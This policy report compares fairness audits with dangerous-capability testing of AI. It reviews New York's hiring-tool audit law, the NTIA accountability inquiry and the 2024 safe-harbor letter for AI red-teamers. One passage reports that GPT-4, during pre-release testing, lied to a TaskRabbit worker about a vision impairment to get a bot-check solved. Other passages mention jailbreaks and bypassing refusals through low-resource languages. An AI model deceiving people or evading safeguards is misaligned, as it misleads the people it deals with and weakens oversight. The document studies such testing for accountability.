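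The ratio also does not show whether a gap could be due to chance. With only 100 applicants of each sex, a tool that treated men and women identically would still produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time.

Some tools give each candidate a score and leave selection to the employer. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023), a critique from the London firm Holistic AI, argues that this measure can miss bias elsewhere in the range of scores. If ten men and ten women apply and five of each score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the five highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those five, no woman gets an interview.

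*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city also left open whether the auditor should examine only the tool or the whole hiring process. A tool might rank women fairly, but if a manager then ignores the ranking, an audit of the tool alone would not detect the problem.

Few employers published audit reports or the required notices. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of nineteen audits in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

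The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override a human decision. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet these conditions, and one that weighs a score no more heavily than other factors can conclude that it has nothing to audit. Outsiders cannot distinguish such an employer from one that uses no tool or one that is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation. Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.80, possibly because employers with worse results had avoided publishing them.

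Auditors also had trouble getting the data. Lara Groves and colleagues, who interviewed practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024), reported that employers and software vendors were often reluctant to share it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino list data reliability among the problems they met while building a compliance tool for their company, Eticas.ai (*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, 2025).

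The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, concludes that the law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. A narrow audit still has advantages. A company can know in advance what the auditor will calculate, the cost is modest, and applicants can compare employers' figures. Raji and colleagues had advised auditors to replace "Is there bias?" with a precise question, such as whether an advertising platform violates a particular part of the Fair Housing Act. In New York, the simple arithmetic did less damage than letting employers decide for themselves whether they were exempt, because a more sophisticated statistic would not have led any employer that considered itself exempt to commission an audit.

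### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Frontier-safety organizations wanted to prevent events that had not happened yet, so they could not start from a record of people harmed. They turned to hazardous-capability testing, which checks whether a model could give serious help with something like a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or could itself act in ways people would struggle to stop.

Outsiders did an early and influential version of this before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI gave more than fifty outside experts early access, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*. One group, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, tested whether the model could keep running on its own by earning money, copying itself to new servers and avoiding shutdown. Its researchers connected GPT-4 to a program that let it run code, write out its reasoning and delegate work to copies of itself. They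 then gave it smaller tasks that this might involve, such as designing a phishing attack on a particular person, setting up another language model on a new server, and getting people to do small jobs through the website TaskRabbit.

In an exchange that became famous, the model asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether the customer was a robot, the model answered that it had a vision impairment. But the center's preliminary conclusion was that GPT-4 could not replicate itself effectively without help. The testers could not train the model further for the task, and they did not test the final version, which OpenAI said was better in some relevant ways.

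Two months later, *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023) set out a general approach. Toby Shevlane wrote it with colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and nonprofits. It defined extreme risks as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The paper recommended that developers test both what a model can do and whether it is inclined to use those abilities to cause harm. It also recommended that they treat any model with the abilities needed for extreme harm as highly dangerous, assuming that someone would misuse it or that it would pursue harmful ends itself. The results would inform decisions about whether to continue training, whether to release the model and how tightly to secure it.

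This approach lets a developer act before anyone gets hurt, but the evidence is indirect. A tester may fail to get dangerous help from a model because the prompts were poor. Even if the model does give such help, that does not show that a criminal could turn the answer into a weapon. Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged that evaluations would miss some risks, including those that depend on conditions in the wider world, and warned against relying too heavily on evaluations.

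The 2023 result for GPT-4 is now only of historical interest, because later models are far better at working unaided. Outside testing has also expanded. The center's evaluation team became a separate nonprofit, METR, and Britain set up a government institute to test advanced models in November 2023. For GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI asked outside red teamers to look for new capabilities and to attack the safeguards against known risks. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues report in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. Developers that grant more access usually do so under private contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The paper reserves the term "frontier AI auditing" for work in which outsiders with access to confidential information verify a company's safety and security claims and practices.

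### How a model can pass one and fail the other

The two practices had settled into different habits by 2024, although individual projects departed from them.

| | Fairness audit | Hazardous-capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A product in use, or one step in a decision such as hiring | A general-purpose model, often before release |
| Standard | Similar error or selection rates across groups, sometimes tied to discrimination law | A level of dangerous ability, usually set by the developer |
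| Harm counted | Unequal treatment of people now | Rare but very large harm in the future |
| Access | A public product or programming interface; for Local Law 144, hiring records | Early versions of the model, sometimes with weaker safeguards |
| Who commissions it | The researchers themselves, or an employer that must comply with a law | The developer, or a government institute by agreement with it |
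| Who reads the result | The public, journalists, regulators and possibly a court | The developer first, then the public in summary |

Suppose a company builds a résumé screener on a language model, and it selects 28 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men with comparable qualifications. The model fails a fairness audit that uses the four-fifths rule. Biosecurity experts then spend a week trying to get the model to help them grow a dangerous virus. It passes their test because it gives them nothing beyond what is in a school textbook.

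The next year, the company switches to a more capable model. The new screener selects 39 women and 40 men, for an impact ratio of 0.98. But when the biologists get past its safeguards, the model finds the mistake in a beginner's laboratory procedure and explains how to correct it. The bias auditors compared applicants and the biologists asked about viruses, so neither group would have noticed what the other found.

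The remedies differ as well. The company might have fixed the first screener by rewriting its instructions, and another employer using the same model with different instructions might never have had the problem. The second model can help with viruses wherever it runs, so any customer who gets past the safeguards can get that help. This is a good reason for fairness auditors to examine particular uses and for frontier-safety testers to concentrate on the model.

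### Whether the dispute is about words

Some of the confusion is certainly over terminology. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as an independent, systematic evaluation, typically against standards set in advance. Read strictly, that definition would exclude both *Gender Shades* and the 2023 tests of GPT-4, since nobody had fixed a passing score for either. "Third party" also has no settled meaning. *Who Audits the Auditors?* uses it for someone with no contract with the company under audit, yet describes New York's law as requiring third-party audits, which employers commission. *Outsider Oversight*, which Raji also co-wrote, uses the term for independent parties engaged to do an audit, and notes that work by academics and journalists isn't conventionally an audit.

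Miranda Bogen's *Assessing AI* (2025), a survey of these terms for the Center for Democracy & Technology, sorts assessments by how broad their question is and how independent the assessor is. The broadest assessments are open-ended searches for any kind of harm, and the narrowest are single measurements, such as the impact ratio. Independence depends on how much the company controls what the assessor may examine and say.

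On this scheme the camps overlap a good deal, since both do open-ended work and both use narrow tests. Fairness researchers sometimes interview affected communities with no fixed list of harms in mind, and OpenAI's red teamers looked for unknown capabilities. A fairness researcher who complains that red teaming isn't a real audit may be objecting to its breadth or to the company's control over it, and a frontier-safety researcher might well share the objection. Bogen notes that "red teaming" covers both searching for unforeseen harms, which needs a broad mix of testers, and attacking a particular safeguard, which may need specialists.

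Even if everyone adopted Bogen's vocabulary and agreed on a narrow test by a fully independent assessor, they would still have to decide whether to test for sex bias in hiring or for help with biological weapons. Better definitions wouldn't settle whether an auditor with a limited budget should put a present injustice to thousands of job applicants before a small chance of a catastrophe, or what counts as enough evidence. A fairness auditor can often point to people whom a system has already treated differently, while a frontier-safety tester has to argue from what a model might enable.

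The two sides' standards cover different harms. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors cover misuse, unintended behavior, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Discrimination could fall under unintended behavior, but it is not listed separately. New York's bias audit does not cover misuse. If legislators mandate "AI audits" without naming the harms, whoever writes the standard will choose which ones to include.

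## The US Commerce Department's accountability inquiry, 2023–2024

In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked the public how to hold AI companies to account. The NTIA is part of the Commerce Department and advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. It works mostly on broadband and radio spectrum, and has no power to regulate AI companies. However, the Copyright Office must consult it about exemptions from Section 1201, one of the laws that worry researchers.

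NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) contained 34 questions. It treated both "cooperative" work, done with a company's help, and "adversarial" work, done without it, as audits. NTIA asked what kept information from outside examiners, whether terms of service, nondisclosure agreements and trade secrets hindered audits, and what policies might ease researchers' access. It also asked whether government should mandate audits, widen access for auditors and researchers, or do something else.

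NTIA mostly listed harms that fairness researchers study, such as discrimination and invasions of privacy. It mentioned "emergent risks" in one question but never asked whether a model could help someone build a weapon, so frontier-safety organizations had to raise that issue themselves.

### Who answered

NTIA received roughly 1,447 written comments, according to the Benton Institute's *NTIA Receives More Than 1,400 Comments on AI Accountability Policy* (2023). The agency's final report, Goodman's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (2024), counts about 1,250 from individuals writing for themselves and about 175 from organizations or people writing on their behalf. Industry sent 48% of the second group (about 84), advocacy nonprofits 37% (about 65), and universities and other research organizations 15%.

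Audits were a secondary concern for many of the individuals. Nearly half were alarmed that companies were training generative AI on copyrighted work without permission. The Association of American Publishers, however, did ask for audits of whether companies had obtained their training material legitimately. Publishers therefore had their own reason to want AI companies' records opened, even though a copyright holder can also sue a researcher who bypasses a digital lock.

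### What the camps asked for

The table gives positions that Goodman quotes or cites from eleven filings. The first four come from digital-rights, research and labor groups concerned with present harms, the next three from frontier-safety organizations, the eighth from a security firm, and the last three from AI companies.

| Commenter | Audits and auditors | Access, licensing and other requests |
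|---|---|---|
| Center for Democracy & Technology | Audits after release as well as before; a warning that companies may avoid rigorous auditors | Disclosure of training data and methods to audiences that include researchers |
| Data & Society | A mandatory accountability framework; alternative funding for auditors, to limit conflicts of interest | Government support for research on assessments that involve the public |
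| Global Partners Digital | Audit teams that include human-rights experts and people from marginalized groups | No liability waivers for AI companies |
| AFL-CIO, the US union federation | Mandatory audits, because self-certification is too weak | No deployment of systems that could violate US law |
| Alignment Research Center | Possibly, required tests for dangerous capabilities before companies train or release much more capable models | For auditors, as much access as someone who had stolen the model |
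| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | Required third-party audits of foundation models and their developers, before and after release | A research interface that gives more trusted researchers more access |
| Center for AI Safety | Checks on information security, safety culture and technical safety | Certification before the release of powerful models |
| Trail of Bits | Independent audits that test verifiable claims instead of using accepted benchmarks | No general licensing scheme for AI |
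| OpenAI | Voluntary commitments on matters such as testing before release | Licenses for future, highly capable models |
| Anthropic | Mandatory adversarial testing before release | Confidential reports to regulators about large training runs |
| Microsoft | Impact assessments and red teaming for high-risk systems | Licenses for foundation models and the companies that run their infrastructure |

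A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other products build on, like the ones behind chatbots.

The AFL-CIO, GovAI and Anthropic all wanted government to require testing, although they feared different things. Commenters from different camps also worried about auditors' independence. The Center for Democracy & Technology wrote that companies "may be reluctant to retain auditors that conduct truly independent and rigorous audits". The Future Society, a nonprofit concerned with general-purpose AI, warned of "liability-washing", in which a company commissions an audit to escape blame later.

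In their filings, two groups made similar objections to testing a product only as its developer intends people to use it, but an auditor could address one group's concern without addressing the other's. The Center for Democracy & Technology objected that audits before release "may not fully capture a model or system's behavior after it is deployed", and wanted auditors to return once an employer or a bank was using the system on real people. The Alignment Research Center called it insufficient to test a model for dangerous behavior "under the terms of its intended deployment". It wanted auditors to attack the model harder, with additional training and specialist tools, because a criminal might do the same.

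Audits with different aims need different amounts of access. Goodman notes that a system's inputs and outputs may be enough to find unlawful discrimination, while a test for malicious use may need much more. The Alignment Research Center pointed to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which keeps a team of examiners inside every major bank in the city. This comparison was an early version of the argument for embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access inside an AI company.

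The Center for AI Safety wanted the government to approve powerful models before their release. OpenAI and Microsoft also supported licensing, although they would have needed licenses themselves. Trail of Bits objected that definitions of AI are so broad that a general licensing scheme would impede ordinary software. Engine, which represents startups, predicted that licensing would create a "regulatory moat" around the companies already in the market. OpenAI's proposal largely avoids Trail of Bits' objection because it would apply only to models likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. Engine's objection still applies, since a newcomer trying to catch up with OpenAI would also need a license.

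Some critics of AI companies distrusted audits. In August 2023, after the comment period had closed, Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center published a framework in which they argued that rules relying mainly on audits "tend to further empower industry leaders", especially if companies audit themselves or hire the auditor. They wanted companies to prove that their products were not harmful. In practice this is close to what the Center for AI Safety proposed, but the three groups had a much wider range of products in mind.

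### Whether the camps coordinated

The camps probably arrived at their requests separately. NTIA's questions explain much of the resemblance, because the agency had asked everyone about mandatory audits, researcher access and certification for auditors. If the camps had coordinated, they would presumably also have agreed on how much access a tester needs, or at least on what to say about licensing. Goodman's editing also makes them seem closer, for instance by putting their two complaints about intended use side by side in one footnote.

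The best evidence of contact between the camps is the filing from the AI Policy and Governance Working Group, scholars and practitioners convened at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The group asked for government-credentialed auditors, a public register of their reports and access for qualified researchers. It also wanted evaluations to follow a shared list of risks that the "research and policy communities" would keep up to date. Some people were therefore already looking for common ground in 2023. There may have been more of these efforts than the filings show, because a public docket doesn't record private conversations.

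### The case against requiring audits

Business groups raised several objections, the strongest of which concerned standards. The HR Policy Association, which represents large employers, said there were no "mature, auditable, and accepted standards" for judging bias and fairness in AI. Without them, two competent auditors could examine the same hiring tool and reach opposite conclusions. The US Chamber of Commerce's technology center put the cost of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars". The Certification Working Group, which favored mandatory measures, replied that this was small compared with the cost of developing an AI system. That may be true for OpenAI, but a small firm would still find an audit hard to afford.

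BSA, a software trade association, preferred that companies be required to conduct internal impact assessments. It argued that forcing companies to publish these would "result in less thorough examinations that do not surface as many issues". This is plausible, since employees write more cautiously when they expect a plaintiff's lawyer to read their work. But this argument is a reason to keep internal reviews confidential, and does little to show that outsiders shouldn't conduct their own.

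Campaigners accepted part of the argument about standards. The Center for Democracy & Technology said that a standard for bias audits may have to specify how much difference between groups is acceptable, which is a political judgment as well as a technical one. The disagreement was over whether to wait for standards before requiring audits. Goodman thought requiring audits would speed up the development of standards and of a profession to apply them. New York's hiring law offers weak support for this, because so few employers published audits under it.

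### The March 2024 report

NTIA published its report on March 27, 2024 (NTIA, 2024). Its principal author, the law professor Ellen Goodman, had criticized weak audits in an article the year before. She and her coauthor, Julia Trehu, coined the term "audit-washing" for using such audits to make a system look better than it is.

The agency sided with the campaigners on the main question. Goodman recommended that federal agencies require independent evaluations and regulatory inspections of high-risk AI systems, in some cases before release and periodically afterward. "High-risk" covered threats to people's rights as well as their safety, so it could include both a biased hiring tool and a model that could help with a cyberattack. She conceded that there were too few auditors to examine all these systems at once, so some requirements might have to start later.

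Alan Davidson, who ran NTIA, compared the proposed system to the audits of public companies' accounts, according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024). AI auditors, however, had nothing similar to the almost universally accepted accounting principles that financial auditors use.

Goodman wanted an audit, at a minimum, to check the company's claims about its system, as Trail of Bits and the accounting firm PwC had recommended. Such a check can often produce a yes-or-no answer, and false advertising is already illegal under consumer-protection law. But a company that made few claims would have little to prove, so she added that an audit should also apply criteria developed through broad consultation, regardless of the company's claims. These would cover matters such as preventing harm and data quality.

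Several smaller recommendations also resemble particular filings. The national register of audits matches the working group's proposal. Google DeepMind had suggested paying people who find flaws in AI systems, and Goodman singled out such bounties as worth pursuing. She drew on the Alignment Research Center and GovAI in recommending that the government help researchers and evaluators get access to AI systems while protecting trade secrets, privacy and security. That meant vetting researchers before they could see sensitive components.

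The White House had already arranged a looser kind of access. In August 2023, thousands of people at the DEF CON hacker conference tried to make leading companies' chatbots misbehave. Alan Mislove, who had sued the government in *Sandvig*, wrote about the event on the White House website. Companies were evidently willing to let large numbers of strangers attack their chatbots at a time and place they had agreed to. Goodman warned that a nondisclosure agreement could still keep red teamers from making their findings public.

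The recommendations were weakest on legal protection. Goodman listed lawsuits against researchers among the main risks of outside access, and observed that *Van Buren* had not ended researchers' fears. Some commenters had proposed a safe harbor from copyright and other claims for research into AI risks. But only a small minority of all commenters discussed safe harbors, and not all of them meant protection for researchers. Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, used the term for protecting companies that made sincere efforts to reduce harm. Global Partners Digital and Senator Dick Durbin opposed letting AI companies escape liability.

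Goodman proposed that the government convene legal experts and others to study liability. She wrote that independent testing may depend on "protection from liability (e.g., perhaps for researchers)", but she did not recommend such protection. Vetted access would not protect someone like the artist whom Midjourney suspended, who had never applied for permission. That same month, researchers published an open letter asking for a safe harbor.

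Critics thought the report already went too far. In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation wanted voluntary frameworks because they can adapt faster than regulation. She also wanted policies that encourage businesses to hire AI developers and engineers, "not divert those resources to hiring more auditors and lawyers".

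### After January 2025

NTIA had produced only advice, so the next administration had no rule to repeal, but it did remove much of the basis for that advice. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had directed the government's standards agency to write guidance on testing. Goodman had counted on that guidance to supply the standards that auditors lacked.

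Parts of the agenda continued in other forms. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to assess its likely effects, which overlaps with Goodman's recommendations for AI that the government uses. The administration's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 called for an "evaluations ecosystem" and government support for the science of testing. Neither document requires private developers to give independent auditors access or protects researchers who test without permission. Campaigners for mandatory audits turned to Congress and the states.

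## The open letter of March 2024

On March 5, 2024, three weeks before NTIA published its report, researchers from MIT, Princeton and Stanford released an open letter asking AI companies to protect outsiders who test their products. They sent it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Midjourney, Mearian reported for *Computerworld*. The signers wanted companies to voluntarily protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits (a legal safe harbor) and from account suspensions (a technical safe harbor). The signers did not ask companies to commission audits or Congress to require them.

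*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, the paper accompanying the letter, contains the detailed case. Longpre and 22 co-authors wrote it. Most were computer scientists, but the group included a law student and an artist. The paper covers only systems already on the market, not tests that a company arranges before a release.

### Evidence that companies deter research

Longpre and colleagues knew of four AI companies that had suspended researchers, and they thought Midjourney had done so most often. They describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and one of their co-authors. He had found that simple prompts could make Midjourney's image generator produce near-copies of copyrighted pictures, even when the user did not intend to infringe.

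Southen told VentureBeat that Midjourney first banned him within eight hours of his investigation and his post about the results. According to the AI critic Gary Marcus, who wrote up the findings with him, the company also wiped Southen's history that day. Midjourney banned Southen twice more, which cost him nearly $300 in total. He says that soon after the first ban, Midjourney changed its terms without telling users, to shift the blame for infringing images onto them.

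In IEEE Spectrum's *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, Marcus and Southen wrote that Midjourney banned them for investigating its training materials. The timing supports their claim, but Midjourney gave no reason. To the company, an account that keeps producing near-copies of protected pictures also looks like one used for piracy.

Longpre and colleagues had a more recent example of a company objecting to tests. In February 2024 OpenAI asked a court to dismiss parts of the *New York Times*' copyright suit, and described the newspaper's testing of ChatGPT as "hacking". The *Times*' lead counsel replied that the newspaper was "simply using OpenAI's products to look for evidence" of copying. The case differs from a company suing a graduate student, because OpenAI was the defendant and its opponent was well funded. Longpre and colleagues do not name any researcher whom an AI company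 had sued for testing.

In informal discussions, they and their colleagues also observed that many researchers wait for someone else to go first and then copy whatever went unpunished. Some choose milder subjects, such as text instead of images, because more disturbing tests seem more likely to cause trouble. Others share a working attack only with close contacts because they don't know whether they should publish it. In a 2024 talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre mentioned the worry that an unwelcome finding might later keep a researcher from getting a job at the company, which neither safe harbor would do much to prevent.

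The authors admit that their sample leaves out anyone too worried to do the research at all, so it may understate the deterrent. But it also consists of people who felt strongly enough about the problem to write or contribute to a paper on it, which could make it overstate the deterrent. They don't report how many people they talked to. They could cite a news report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying the social media platform X for fear of a lawsuit, but they had no comparable number for AI.

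To show how useful outside testing is, they also cite about twenty studies of attacks on AI models and related weaknesses, many of them on commercial products whose terms forbade such work. One might expect fewer such studies if the terms were a serious obstacle. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, answered that labs with direct connections to the companies do much of this research, while thousands of less connected researchers may be unwilling to take the risk. This is plausible and fits what the authors heard about access programs, but published studies can't confirm it because they don't include the projects researchers abandoned.

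### What seven companies allowed

Longpre and colleagues also read the public policies of seven developers, which is evidence that anyone could check. All seven published rules on acceptable use. Their other findings, as of early 2024, were as follows:

| Company | Legal safe harbor | Bug bounty for security flaws | Access program for researchers | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives reasons for blocking a request | Appeals process |
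|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partial: security and some model research | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Partial: security only | No | Partial | Yes | No | No |
| Google | No | Yes | No | No | Partial | No |
| Meta | Partial: security only | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cohere | Partial: permits stress testing | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Inflection | No | No | No | No | Partial | Yes |
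| Midjourney | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, allowed "intentional stress testing" and adversarial attacks as long as testers reported any prohibited output immediately. It made no explicit promise not to sue.

The text of "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" credits Google with a safe harbor and Anthropic with a bug bounty, but the paper's table credits neither. The table also marks Cohere as having a program for researchers, but the explanation of the marks leaves it out. These inconsistencies don't change the main result, that no company had a full legal safe harbor for research beyond security.

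A larger weakness is that the table covers what companies published, not what they did. It credits Midjourney with an appeals process, yet the authors cite Southen as a researcher who lost his account without an opportunity to appeal. OpenAI had said it was important "for the broader world to be able to evaluate our research and products", but nobody replied when the authors emailed its address for research questions to ask whether its usage policy had exemptions for research.

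### The legal safe harbor

Longpre and colleagues wrote their proposed promises in words that a company could paste into its own policy. The legal part has five:

- The company will not sue, or threaten to sue, anyone who does good-faith research and follows its vulnerability disclosure policy. It matters that this covers threats, because a lawyer's letter can end a study before any judge hears of it.
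- It will not bring a claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act over bypassed technical protections. This deals with Section 1201, as far as the company's own claims go.
- It considers the research "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and similar state laws. This would also make a prosecution harder.
- It waives any of its terms that would forbid the research, for that research only. Otherwise the researcher would still be in breach of contract.
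- If somebody else sues her, the company will "take steps to make known" that she acted in good faith. That might impress a judge, but it would not stop the suit or pay her lawyer.

The authors wanted these promises to cover tests for any flaw, including every kind of output that a company's usage policy forbids, but their draft doesn't quite do this. Its sentence on the CFAA says that the company authorizes "your security research", a phrase left over from the security policies they were trying to broaden. If a company copied that sentence word for word, it would be unclear whether the company had authorized a test for sex bias.

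At first, they also wrote that companies should commit to "indemnifying" public-interest research. Indemnifying someone normally means covering their losses, which none of the five promises does. *Position* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), the version for a machine-learning conference that July, changed the word to "protecting".

The most important condition, in their view, was that a company should not alone decide who is acting in good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic had reserved for themselves. If a company sued, a court would look at what the researcher had done. They took this approach from the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2022 proposal for research on social media.

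### What the researcher owes in return

To qualify for either safe harbor, researchers would have to follow the customary rules for disclosing vulnerabilities, such as testing only the systems on the company's list and deleting any private data that a flaw exposes. They would also have to avoid disrupting the service, destroying data or making the product worse for other users.

The usual 90 days of confidentiality would also apply, or longer if publishing the details would break the law. In ordinary software, the delay gives the company time to fix a flaw before criminals learn about it, and the deadline stops the company from suppressing the report.

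Flaws in AI models fit a 90-day disclosure schedule less well. A company can patch a login page, but it may have no quick way to stop a model from favoring male applicants. OpenAI wrote in its bug-bounty rules that model safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Keeping the bias finding secret for 90 days would mostly delay telling the applicants. It is harder to decide when to publish a way around a model's safeguards against helping with weapons, because the method may still work after the 90 days end.

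An attack may also work on several companies' models. Longpre said in his talk that a researcher who finds such an attack may have to hunt for individual employees' email addresses at each company, and may not know which other products are affected. Academics also hurry to post their results before a rival does. The proposed rules don't specify how the 90 days would run if one company answered immediately and another never did.

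### Two ways to protect accounts

Under the technical safe harbor the authors wanted, companies would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize good-faith researchers and would never restrict a study because its results might hurt the company. In their announcement of the letter on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website, the authors said the safe harbor should also cover measures such as rate limits, which slow a study without ending it.

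They accepted that companies must be able to suspend accounts, and proposed two ways of telling researchers from criminals.

Under advance review, companies would let universities, government bodies or nonprofits decide who may test. Suppose a doctoral student wants to know whether a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests in English also refuses them in a language with little text online. Zheng-Xin Yong, one of the 23 authors, had found that GPT-4 often failed to refuse them. The student would apply to her university, which would give her access through its own key to the company's programming interface. The company could trace her activity to that key, and the university would be responsible for any misuse.

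The authors suggested starting with the National AI Research Resource, a US government pilot program through which AI companies already donated computing credits. They also pointed to Meta, which had shared user data with academics through the University of Michigan. They conceded that the scheme could fail if companies accepted only a few partners or excluded their critics. A university would also have to answer for its researchers, so it might well turn down the riskiest projects, which are often the ones a company's own staff would find most useful.

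The other way is to let the company suspend accounts first and have someone independent review the decision. Under this proposal, the student would still start by filling in a form with her name, key, university, timetable and the forbidden topics she expected to raise. If the company's systems later flagged her account, its staff would use the form to check whether she belonged to a recognized institution, whether her prompts matched her stated plan, and whether she had broken the disclosure rules, for example by publishing early.

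If the company found nothing wrong but was still worried, it could suspend the researcher and explain why to her supervisor. She could then appeal, ideally to an impartial reviewer with a set deadline for deciding, such as 30 days. If necessary, the company could ask the head of her department to vouch for the work.

This would probably screen out most impostors, but it would not have protected Southen. He was an artist without a university, and under the sketch a company may suspend any flagged account that has no form on file. Journalists would also have to tell the company in advance what they were looking for. The legal safe harbor protects anyone who behaves properly, while the detailed version of the technical one mainly protects academics and staff of established research groups. The paper also says more generally that anyone suspended during public-interest research should be able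 to appeal. To follow this principle, a company would have to review cases like Southen's without a form to check.

### Who signed

More than 150 people had signed by the time of Mearian's report, and more than 300 soon afterward, according to ETCentric's *Researchers Call for Safe Harbor for the Evaluation of AI Tools*. Klyman and colleagues put the eventual total at over 350. ETCentric described the signers as researchers, academics, creatives, journalists and legal professionals.

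Academics were prominent among the signers, including professors from MIT and several Ivy League universities. Executives at Mozilla and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, also signed. Dhanaraj Thakur signed as research director of the Center for Democracy & Technology, one of the groups that had told NTIA about present harms. Another signer, Subhabrata Majumdar, was president of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, which wants communities to be able to find and reduce flaws in the AI systems that affect them.

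Frontier-safety organizations were much less visible. Mearian named no signers from such organizations, and none of the paper's 23 authors listed one as an employer. The harms Mearian cited from the campaign were bias, copyright infringement and non-consensual intimate images, and a reader could have taken the letter for a project of the other two camps.

The paper is broader. Longpre and colleagues included AI help with weapons of mass destruction among the risks that outsiders should test for, and cited work from the Centre for the Governance of AI on a special interface for researchers. They also thanked Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote a paper arguing that rigorous audits need more than black-box access.

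Longpre later made the case to a frontier-safety audience, in the talk posted by the research nonprofit FAR.AI. He began by saying he didn't need to convince anybody there, and remarked that many of his listeners had connections to elite labs. Those connections may be one reason the frontier-safety camp had not led the campaign. An organization that tests a model by agreement with its developer already has permission and is less likely to lose its account.

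People with different fears about AI could also easily support the request. Signers did not need a view on whether biased hiring or engineered viruses mattered more, and a safe harbor would not slow a company's research. By contrast, another open letter in 2023 had called on AI labs to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, which anyone who thought the danger exaggerated had reason to reject.

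### The case against a safe harbor

A company's most obvious worry is that criminals would pose as researchers. The authors replied that the protection depends on conduct. Someone who extracts instructions for a nerve agent and uses them has broken the rules, even if he called himself a researcher, and the company can still sue him. This is a good answer for the legal safe harbor but a much weaker one for the technical safe harbor, because by the time a reviewer discovers the lie, the criminal already has the instructions.

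Longpre told his audience that the commitments were "verifiable and do not protect malicious use". A company can verify some of them, for example by checking whether a report arrived on time, but it can't see what a tester does with the model's answers on her own computer.

Klyman and colleagues went further and wrote that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks", since foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. That claim is too strong, because even if a government with a large budget may find an attack unaided, publishing it also reveals it to people who would never have found it. This is why the authors ask researchers to keep findings confidential for a time. It is more defensible to claim that the benefit outweighs the added risk. Longpre and colleagues say in the paper that they believe this, but that their argument needs to engage more fully with opponents and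 needs more data on the trade-off.

Companies also worry that each additional tester might extract confidential data from a system and publish it. Disclosure rules normally forbid this, but the authors admitted that a company would find it harder to make sure everyone complied as the number of researchers grew.

Someone who distrusts the companies might object that they would still judge good faith, since they would write the disclosure policy, choose the universities and decide whom to suspend. They could also decline to renew the promise, because it is voluntary. The proposal would have a court judge lawsuits and independent reviewers judge suspensions. That would be an improvement on "sole discretion", but it works only if the company agrees to be bound by the reviewers' decisions, and the proposal describes independent review of appeals as an ideal, not a requirement.

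The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA) saw some value even in a voluntary policy. In *ARVA Announces Support for Open Letter on Voluntary Safe Harbor Protections*, Blili-Hamelin, Anderson and colleagues argued that companies that start accepting reports of harmful flaws get a chance to learn how to act on them, which could lead to deeper changes.

An outsider who tested whether an image generator would produce sexual pictures of children could still face prosecution. Longpre and colleagues had no remedy of their own for criminal law, and asked governments to publish clear guidelines for such testing and, where appropriate, to create safe harbors. They thought a policy statement like the Justice Department's could help, but that a guarantee might need a statute. They wrote the proposal around US law and left others to work out how it might apply elsewhere.

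### How the companies responded

In late January 2024, before the letter came out, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the paper. Longpre and colleagues judged this the closest any company had come to a full legal safe harbor, but found it unclear which activities it protected.

That July, it was still somewhat unclear whether OpenAI's safe harbor covered research on jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. In its policy on Bugcrowd, a website that runs bug bounties, OpenAI promised safe harbor for "model issues research conducted in accordance with this policy". But it also told researchers to test only systems that were in scope, and it listed jailbreaks as out of scope for the bounty. OpenAI probably meant that it would protect researchers who reported jailbreaks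 through the correct form but would not normally pay them, though it offered up to $20,000 for a security flaw. A nervous researcher might still want a lawyer to confirm that reading.

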